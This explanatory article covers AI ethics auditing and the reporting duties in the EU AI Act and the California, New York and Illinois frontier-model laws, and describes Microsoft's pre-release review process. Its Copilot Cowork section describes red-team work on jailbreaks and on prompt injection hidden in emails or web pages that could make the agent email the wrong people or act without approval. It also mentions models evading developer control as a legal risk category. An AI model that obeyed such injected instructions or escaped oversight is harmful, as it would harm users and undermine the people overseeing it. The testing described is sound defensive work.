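# Monitoring, reporting and auditing of AI ethics: what companies do and what the law requires

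## What it means to monitor, report on and audit AI

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence can check their systems against ethical and safety standards, publish what they find and let outsiders verify it. As of December 2026, several laws require some developers to report on their models, but these laws apply to few firms and mostly cover catastrophic risk, meaning single incidents with dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. General reporting on AI ethics, such as whether a product treats people fairly or protects their privacy, is still largely voluntary.

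Few firms meet the thresholds in American state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier models", defined in all three as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, also exceeds $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients. A business that only uses someone else's model has no reporting duty under any of the three laws.

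### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Suppose a retailer receives more job applications than its staff can read. It buys access to a large language model from an AI company, and its engineers build a screening tool around the model. The tool has a page where recruiters upload CVs, a written instruction describing the job, and a cut-off score below which no human reads the application. The model is the trained program the AI company supplies, and the system is the whole tool, including the cut-off.

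An AI company may test its model carefully and publish good results, and a retailer using that model may still turn away qualified older applicants because its instruction to the model favours recent graduates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, uses the term "abstraction error" for judging the overall risk by examining only one component.

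Legal texts do not always distinguish AI models from AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes definitions of "AI model" as sparse and often derived from definitions of "system". California's SB 53 describes an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words for an AI system. It also defines a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks and go into many products, but does not define "AI model" itself. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents treats a user interface as a system component, so a model with an interface normally counts as a system.

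The developer builds or trains a model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own business. EU law calls the developer a provider, and one company can be both provider and deployer under the Act's definitions (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). The AI company is the provider of the model. The retailer is a deployer, but it would also be the provider of the screening tool because it built the tool and put it into service under its own name. If it had bought a finished screening product from a vendor, it would only be a deployer.

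AI ethics covers the standards of fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability by which people judge AI systems. Catastrophic risk is a small part of it. If the retailer's tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, that is an ethical failure and possibly an unlawful one, but it is not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, however many women the tool rejects. California's definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

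Some reporting laws are broader. The EU concept of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, though it concerns the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, not a retailer's cut-off score. According to the bill digest hosted by CalMatters, another California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data, regardless of the level of risk.

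### Assessing, reviewing, auditing, monitoring, reporting

Before the retailer starts using the tool, it can write an impact assessment, its own estimate of whom the tool may harm and how. For example, the tool might give low scores to people with career gaps or people writing in a second language. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) traces the practice to environmental impact assessments and assigns it to whoever creates or commissions the system.

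In a pre-release review, someone with the authority to stop the launch reads the assessment and the test results, then decides whether to approve the tool, refuse it, or approve it with a condition. One such condition might be that a recruiter must read every application the tool rejects in its first three months.

In an audit, someone who is not responsible for the tool checks it against stated criteria. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) starts from a software engineering standard that defines an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, plans and procedures. An auditor of the hiring tool might submit identical CVs under different names and compare the scores, a method that social scientists first used on human employers. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK call this a bias audit and distinguish it from a regulatory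 inspection, which checks whether the whole system and the organisation around it comply with the law. A bias audit needs much less cooperation from the company than an inspection does, but it detects only the kinds of bias it tests for, so a tool that passes a test for sex bias may still discriminate by age.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between two things an auditor may do. Evaluation measures how a system behaves, while verification checks whether a particular claim is true. If the AI company has told the retailer that its model scores men's and women's CVs alike, testing that claim is verification.

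The retailer monitors the tool for as long as it screens real applicants, tracking what share of each group the tool passes and collecting complaints. The EU Act's term for the provider's version is post-market monitoring, which means gathering and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for correction. An audit cannot replace monitoring, because the AI company may update the model that the tool runs on. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. After a year, or after a failure, the retailer can also hold a post-project review to compare what it intended with what happened and assign changes.

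A report presents the findings of any of these activities to somebody else. It does not prove that an audit took place, since a company can report at length on tests that nobody outside it has checked. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled understanding of "algorithmic audit" and points out that a law using the word may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. An applicant who hears that a hiring tool "passed an audit" therefore learns very little without knowing the criteria and the auditor's name.

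### Who audits, and who pays

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. Employees carry out first-party, or internal, audits, and contractors carry out second-party audits. They define a third-party audit as one carried out by someone with no contractual relationship to the company. They interviewed ten leading figures in the field and surveyed 152 people, of whom 56 had worked on an audit.

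Internal auditors see the most and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public rarely learns what they found. In one exception, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Internal auditors also answer to an employer that may not want to know about problems. Several interviewees described company lawyers who resisted audits because they thought a firm was safer from legal inquiry if it had never measured how much its models discriminate.

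Contractors offer an outside view, but the client pays them and usually controls what they may publish. Researchers under contract to pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. Other academics objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the study as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded it and company employees had co-written it. HireVue, another screening company, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

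Auditors who have no contract with the company they audit can publish what they like, and their work has done the most to make the public aware of harm from algorithms. In the *Gender Shades* study, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis products and found that they misclassified darker-skinned women most often. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 per cent, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK. But these auditors have limited access and mostly see only a system's inputs and outputs. A journalist interviewed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues also described constantly worrying that collecting data from a website in breach of its terms might be a crime under American computer-fraud law.

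In the survey, no internal auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, but 58 per cent of contracted auditors and 50 per cent of independent ones did. The groups were very small (12, 16 and 11 people), so the exact percentages mean little, but the direction fits what the interviewees described. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said that contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, so the auditors with the least access are the only ones who share their findings publicly. Access does not guarantee results either, as 80 per cent of the auditors in the survey had recommended changes that the company never made.

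Statutes and much recent writing use "third party" for any outside auditor, paid or not. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an independent bias audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* explains that, in practice, a contractor working for the employer does this audit. Illinois will require large frontier developers to retain an "independent third party" every year from 2028. The developer may pay that auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. Costanza-Chock and colleagues would class both kinds of audit as second-party audits.

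Who pays the auditor matters because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedent in other fields for auditors being compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. Brundage and colleagues see the same risk of rubber-stamping in AI and list other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers or from a pool run by a regulator. They do not yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

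### Who receives a report, and what compels it

A report can go to the public, a regulator or a customer, and each may learn different things. The AI company in the example might publish a system card, a document describing a model or product's uses, limits and test results. It might also file a confidential risk summary with a state agency. It would give the retailer what the EU Act calls instructions for use, which explain a system's intended purpose and proper operation. A rejected job applicant can read only the public documents. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of their models, and the law exempts those summaries from public-records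 requests.

The duty to report can come from a company's own promise, from a contract or from a law. A promise is easy to make, and there may be no one who can enforce it. A contract is binding, but the company owes its duties only to the other parties. The retailer could insist on seeing test results by sex and age, or on notice before the AI company changes the model, without outsiders ever knowing. Brundage and colleagues found that contracts also govern almost all outside evaluation of advanced models, on terms that regulators and the public rarely see.

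A law can also make a company's own commitments binding. California requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The company decides most of the commitments in its framework, which the state then enforces.

### From voluntary principles to the first statutes

Model cards, the ancestors of today's system cards, began as a proposal about fairness. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. The record would state who built the model and what it is and is not for, and would break down test results by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. To show why combinations matter, the paper cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against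 General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. They missed that the secretaries were all white and the factory workers all men. The intended readers of model cards included regulators, buyers and the people a model affects, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

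The proposal came when many organisations were publishing ethical principles. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 such initiatives and the criticism that the principles were vague and offered little accountability. Model cards spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) drew on some 32,000 of them. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on transparency. By October 2023 nine of them had made voluntary commitments to the White House on managing AI risks, yet the highest score was 54 out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, found that the average had dropped to 40 from 58 a year earlier. They had changed the indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but the 2025 scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which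 shows how much voluntary reporting depends on the company. Legislators had meanwhile begun to act. The EU's provisions on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. On 29 September California became the first American state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In its findings, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but judged that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The statute accepts a model card or system card as the mandatory transparency report, but it does not require the results by sex, age or skin type that model cards were invented to show.

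## Deciding whether the law requires a report on a model

Whether a company must report on a model depends on where it offers the model, how much computing trained it, how much the developer earns and what people use the finished system for. No single law applies all four tests. The EU's AI Act disregards revenue when it decides who has duties, for example, and the American frontier laws disregard use. A company can take the questions in this order:

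1. Where does the company offer the model? The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, including those from developers with no European office. New York's law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a side-by-side table for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that California's law has no such limit. A developer that puts its model online for everyone should check all of these laws.
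2. How much computing trained the model? The thresholds are 10^23 and 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the American states. A company that trained nothing can usually skip to the last question.
3. How much does the developer earn? The $500 million threshold for the heaviest duties in the American frontier laws applies to revenue in the previous calendar year. The count includes the revenue of companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.
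4. What do people use the system for? Laws on hiring, lending and similar decisions can bind a company that has never trained a model, though the EU's main rules of this kind do not apply until December 2027.

A developer without an exact count of the operations used in training can estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. The 10^26 threshold is about 500 times higher. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $140 million, so few companies train models that large. The state laws also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a model can start below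 the threshold and cross it after release.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The lowest threshold helps decide whether the AI Act's duties on models apply at all. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the European Commission's guidelines define general-purpose models as those that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The Commission's *General FAQ* says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The developer of a model just below the threshold therefore has a good argument for being exempt, but no guarantee.

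The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists four documents that providers of these models normally need: technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

The technical documentation is for regulators. It describes the model's design, the training process, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. The provider keeps it up to date and gives it to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on request. The information for downstream providers goes to companies that build the model into their own products, such as the maker of a hiring tool, because they need to understand what the model can and cannot do.

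The copyright policy explains how the provider will comply with EU copyright law, including when publishers have opted their work out of data mining. Of the four documents the Act requires, only the training-data summary must be public, and the Commission has published a template for it. An outsider can learn in broad terms what data a model was trained on but has no legal right to see how it performed in the provider's tests. Providers of free, open-source models need only the copyright policy and the public summary, unless their model poses systemic risk.

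The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the AI Office without delay, according to the European Commission. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Act does not require them to publish the evaluations. Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice promise to send the AI Office a detailed report on each of these models, but the public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it would help to manage the risk.

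These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. The AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company with several models may therefore have to produce documents for its newest model but not yet for an older one that more people use. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which date applies to each model and to record their reasons.

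### Frontier models in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, even if it has nothing to sell yet. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the two other statutes list the same ten topics for a large frontier developer's framework. It has to explain:

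- how the company uses national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- what thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what safeguards it applies when an assessment points to such a risk;
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- when it updates the framework, and which changes to a model are large enough to need a new report;
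- how it protects the weights of unreleased models, meaning the trained numbers that anyone would need to copy them;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- what internal governance ensures that all this happens;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets round human oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. Gluck thinks the difference between "handles" and "approaches" may have no practical effect. Gluck also points out that neither California nor New York requires any specific test. Illinois does not either. This probably matters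 more than the wording, because two companies can publish frameworks on the same ten topics and test their models to very different standards.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It does not include test results. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Illinois also requires the added summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

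Here, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A laboratory can therefore send a model to outside testers, or let thousands of its own employees use it, without publishing a transparency report.

The law covers those in-house uses through confidential risk summaries, which large frontier developers send to the state every three months by default. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it. In New York the summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statutes keep these summaries separate from the published transparency report and exempt them from public-records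 requests, although Gluck's table describes them as part of that report. New York's exemption cites the wrong section of the act, apparently because of a drafting error, but its intention is clear.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. It identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for officials, but does not describe how the model behaves. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. New York has already opened registration, and companies must file by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

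The start dates and maximum fines for large frontier developers are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Confidential summaries | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure statement | None | 1 January 2027, then every two years | 1 January 2027, then every year |
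| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

California's dates follow from the day its act took effect, 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Law firms describe the Illinois dates differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of many of the substantive duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is more specific, giving 2027 for the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules and 2028 for the framework and audit.

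The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports the more specific account and also shows when the transparency report requirement begins. Only the framework and the annual independent audit have the later date. The transparency report and the confidential summaries have no date of their own, so they are required from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. A developer that waited until 2028 to publish its first Illinois transparency report would be breaking the law for a year.

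From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments the developer made under its framework, but the state does not require a framework until 2028. This mismatch should cause little trouble, since large developers already need a framework in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start from the material they have prepared for the other two states.

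Only large frontier developers face the fines in the table. They can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits, or breaking their own framework. In Illinois, they can also be fined for failing to have the audit done. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Operating without a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois can cost a further $1,000 a day. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but none of the three statutes sets a fine for failing to do so.

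A company can also comply fully and still leave a good deal out of its public report. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so the company need not count a model's repeating dangerous instructions that anyone can find in a library. The ban on false statements does not cover those that the company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

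The requirements may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The definitions would change only if the legislature acted on that advice. New York's office can move faster, because the RAISE Act lets it make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements without a new statute.

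### Laws about training data and particular uses

California's AB 2013 applies regardless of the developer's revenue or how much computing it used. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the developer of a generative AI system released since 1 January 2022 and publicly available to Californians must post documentation of the training data on its website. The documentation includes where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The requirement took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 covers far more companies than SB 53. Like the EU's public summary, the documentation describes what went into a model rather than how the model behaves.

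Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI law, regulates the use of automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The information it requires is mainly for the businesses that use these tools and the people the decisions affect. It does not require a public report on a model.

The EU's rules on high-risk systems also depend on what a system is used for, and they will eventually require much more paperwork than Colorado's law. They cover AI in areas such as recruitment, education and credit. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main requirements for providers from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that certain EU product laws already cover. Until December 2027, the maker of a hiring tool does not have to produce the technical file that the AI Act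 will require.

The postponement did not affect the Act's rules on disclosing the use of AI, most of which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and companies that publish deepfakes must label them. A company can satisfy these rules with a line of text on a screen, without assessing the model or reporting on it.

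South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines the two approaches. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on AI in a "high-impact" field such as medical care or loan screening. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations must also manage the risks and report their measures to the science ministry. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. China has a different kind of rule, which covers the ethics review of AI projects.

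### Federal law and listed companies in the United States

As of December 2026, no American federal statute requires a company to report on an AI model. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. California and New York can let a developer follow designated federal rules on incident reporting instead of their own. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if they also require independent audits.

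Securities law applies to AI companies with shares listed in the United States, but its purpose is to protect investors. A listed company must describe in its annual report the main factors that make its shares risky, and it must not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important. There is no separate form for AI. A listed laboratory would have to disclose that a lawsuit over its training data could seriously reduce its income, but it would not have to disclose that its model gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English unless the problem was large enough to matter to investors.

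A company can still break the law by making a false claim about its product. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company, had misled investors by claiming that its AI system for drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order-taking. Most orders still needed a person's help.

### Four companies

Suppose a Californian laboratory earned $12 billion last year and releases a model worldwide in December 2026, after training it with 5 × 10^26 operations. That is five times the American threshold and fifty times the EU threshold for systemic risk, so almost all the reporting requirements apply. In California, the laboratory must already have a framework. On or before the release date, it must publish a transparency report that includes the risk summaries, and post the training-data documentation under AB 2013.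 It must also send its confidential summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services.

For the EU, the same laboratory prepares all four documents, publishes the training-data summary, notifies the AI Office and carries out the extra duties for systemic risk. It must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois by 1 January 2027. After that, a single system card can serve as the transparency report in all three states if it has a machine-readable version of the summaries for Illinois.

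The fine for a first violation in any of the three states is at most $1 million, about 44 minutes of the laboratory's turnover. The maximum in the EU is 3 per cent of its turnover, or $360 million. State penalties can add up over several violations, but the publicity of a lawsuit would probably do more harm to a company of this size than the fine.

A start-up with $40 million in revenue whose investors paid for a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model in California, it can satisfy SB 53's reporting rule with the seven basic items, and it must report any critical safety incident. It does not have to write a framework, publish a risk assessment or send the state any summaries. The same will be true in New York and Illinois from January 2027. The start-up must also provide the training-data documentation required by AB 2013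 if Californians can use the model.

If the start-up sells the model in the EU, however, it has the same duties as the $12 billion laboratory, because the AI Act has no revenue threshold and the model is at twelve times the threshold for systemic risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent of the start-up's turnover is only $1.2 million, so its maximum is €15 million, more than a third of what it earns in a year. In the US, the start-up would count as a large frontier developer if a group with $600 million in revenue took control of it, because the laws there add the revenue of affiliates.

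The third company is a small European developer with €2 million in annual revenue. It sells access to the 8-billion-parameter language model described earlier, which took about 1.9 × 10^23 operations to train. That is just above the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model and far below the one for systemic risk. The developer needs the four basic documents now if the model came out in 2026, but generally has until August 2027 if it came out in June 2025. If it released the model under a free, open-source licence, it would need only the copyright policy and the public summary.

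The maximum fine for this developer is also €15 million, seven and a half times its revenue, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The American frontier laws do not apply. AB 2013 applies if Californians can use the model, and a small European company could easily overlook that law. If the developer had trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, training would have taken 3.6 × 10^22 operations, and under the Commission's guidelines the developer would probably have had no EU duties as a model provider.

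Finally, a bank with $8 billion in revenue buys access to a large laboratory's model and uses it to help decide which customers get loans. The bank's revenue is sixteen times the threshold for a large frontier developer, but it has not trained a frontier model, so it has no reporting duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Adapting the model to its own loan records would be unlikely to change this. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The EU's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the changes take more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. If the laboratory trained the model with 3 × 10^25 operations and the bank's changes took 10^20, the bank used about three millionths of the original computing.

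The bank's duties come from its use of the model. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so if the bank lends in Europe, the Act's main requirements will apply to it from 2 December 2027. If it lends in Colorado, it needs to check SB 26-189. Federal credit law already requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used a model. None of these laws requires the bank to publish a report on the model in December 2026, even though its customers are the people the model is most likely to harm.

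### Ethical matters that the model laws leave out

No law on AI models requires a company to publish how its model treats people of different sexes, ages or ethnic groups. The American transparency reports can omit bias because it does not count as a catastrophic risk. The EU's technical documentation must describe any methods the provider used to detect bias in its data. The description covers methods, not test results, and regulators see it only if they ask for it. A provider whose model poses systemic risk may also have to consider large-scale discrimination in its risk assessment, but the Act does not require it to publish that assessment.

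The EU requires a model's technical documentation to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, but this documentation is for regulators rather than the public. There is no equivalent requirement for the water that data centres use or for the carbon emissions from running the model after release. The American frontier laws do not address the environment.

None of the laws on models described here requires a developer to report on labour conditions. It can comply with all of them without disclosing what it pays the people who label its training data, or what care it offers those whose job is to review violent and sexual material so that the model will refuse to produce it.

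## Reviewing an AI project before release

The laws on AI models leave most ethical matters to the companies, so a new product's fairness and its safety for ordinary users depend largely on what its maker checks before launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's review process at length but does not disclose how often reviews stop a product.

### From the intake form to the decision

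A review usually begins with a form. At Microsoft, an employee with a new generative AI product or feature answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the requirements it must meet. Microsoft does not publish the questions. For the retailer's hiring tool, sensible questions would be whom the tool assesses, what data it uses and whether a recruiter sees the result before it takes effect. Factual questions work better than asking a team whether its product is risky, because the team has a reason to answer no. But one wrong answer can leave a dangerous product with requirements that are too light, and Microsoft has added quality checks on how requirements are assigned.

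Most products then follow the standard requirements for their type. A product needs a further Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might;
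- restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as cameras with computer vision might if they discouraged people from assembling in public.

The hiring tool would qualify under the first of these. The review applies regardless of the amount of computing used to train the model or the company's revenue, so it covers many products that the frontier laws do not. Microsoft also has a list of restricted uses. When it deploys another company's AI application, it does not allow restricted uses, whatever safeguards the team offers.

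The product team then tests its own work, and central teams test the products that could have the most serious effects. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Ten outside firms helped with general testing, and eight firms and government institutes contributed expertise on severe risks such as biological weapons. The company reviews thousands of products and features a year, so most probably launch without being tested by the Red Team.

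When a test finds a problem, the team adds a safeguard and tests again. Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1 went through five rounds of this. In the last round, the team noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. Almost every review requires a similar judgement, because a safeguard strong enough to stop all harmful outputs would often make the product useless.

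The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, works with the product's engineers on Sensitive Use cases. The Responsible AI Council sits above it and is co-led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council's members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales, and it holds oversight meetings every quarter. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft describes the council and the committee as overseeing the programme, but does not say whether either votes on individual products, or who can refuse a launch that the head of a product division wants.

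Reviews often approve a project with conditions. In May 2026, Microsoft opened Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own records, to selected American users aged 18 and over. The team had done its user research with the same population. A staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect, if someone checks the results before the next stage begins.

### What Microsoft's figures leave out

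From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about ten reviews and two cases per working day. The Sensitive Uses team has received over 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in those twelve months. More than 30 per cent of the Sensitive Use cases from those twelve months involved agents or other systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30 per cent were custom projects for customers, and about a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences.

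Microsoft does not say how many reviews ended in refusal, delay or redesign. It describes the 2,500 in one place as cases submitted for guidance and in another as releases it assessed. All of the case studies are of products that reached users. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the reviewers are.

A refusal rate would be hard to interpret on its own. A low rate could mean that reviewers approve whatever they are sent, or that teams get good advice early and drop their worst ideas before review. Publishing how many products were withdrawn, delayed or redesigned, and why, would help to distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft already publishes a similar breakdown of the AI faults that people report to it. For instance, it classed 28 per cent of the 2025 cases as "not a vulnerability". It could categorise its reviews in the same way without naming any product.

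### One product: Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that does office work inside Microsoft 365. A user might ask it to find a free hour for six people, write an agenda and email it to them. If Cowork misunderstands a request, it may send the wrong document to a client, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Microsoft put Cowork through a Sensitive Use review because of these agentic capabilities, but does not specify which of the three criteria applied.

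The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team first listed the main risks. Users might write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round the system's rules. Outsiders might use prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page for Cowork to read and follow. Cowork might also produce harmful content or make mistakes.

The team building Cowork then ran its own tests. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, the public document on the product's uses and limits, the team checked whether Cowork finished its tasks and used the right recipients and content. Testers also tried to manipulate it into emailing the wrong people or acting without approval. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks it had identified, but it gives no scores and no baseline for the comparison.

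The tests also relied partly on a language model to grade the results. Microsoft acknowledges that its own researchers have found serious weaknesses in this method and warn that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. The company combined the model's grades with automated classifiers and some manual testing, but without the scores, a customer cannot judge how much the manual testing corrected.

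Cowork's main safeguard is user approval. It shows a preview before it sends an email, posts a message or schedules a meeting, and the user can approve or cancel. It can access only the files and services the user's account can already access. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or profile people by protected characteristics, such as race.

However, Cowork need not ask for approval if the user gave permission in the original instructions. The user can also choose "Don't ask again" for one type of action until the conversation ends, and someone who does this on the first of twenty emails may never read the other nineteen.

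Microsoft relies on customers to observe other limits. In the application card, it tells users to avoid anything that could seriously injure someone or affect their access to work, credit, housing or healthcare. Both risks are among the criteria for a Sensitive Use review, so Microsoft has passed part of the risk on to businesses that may have no review process of their own.

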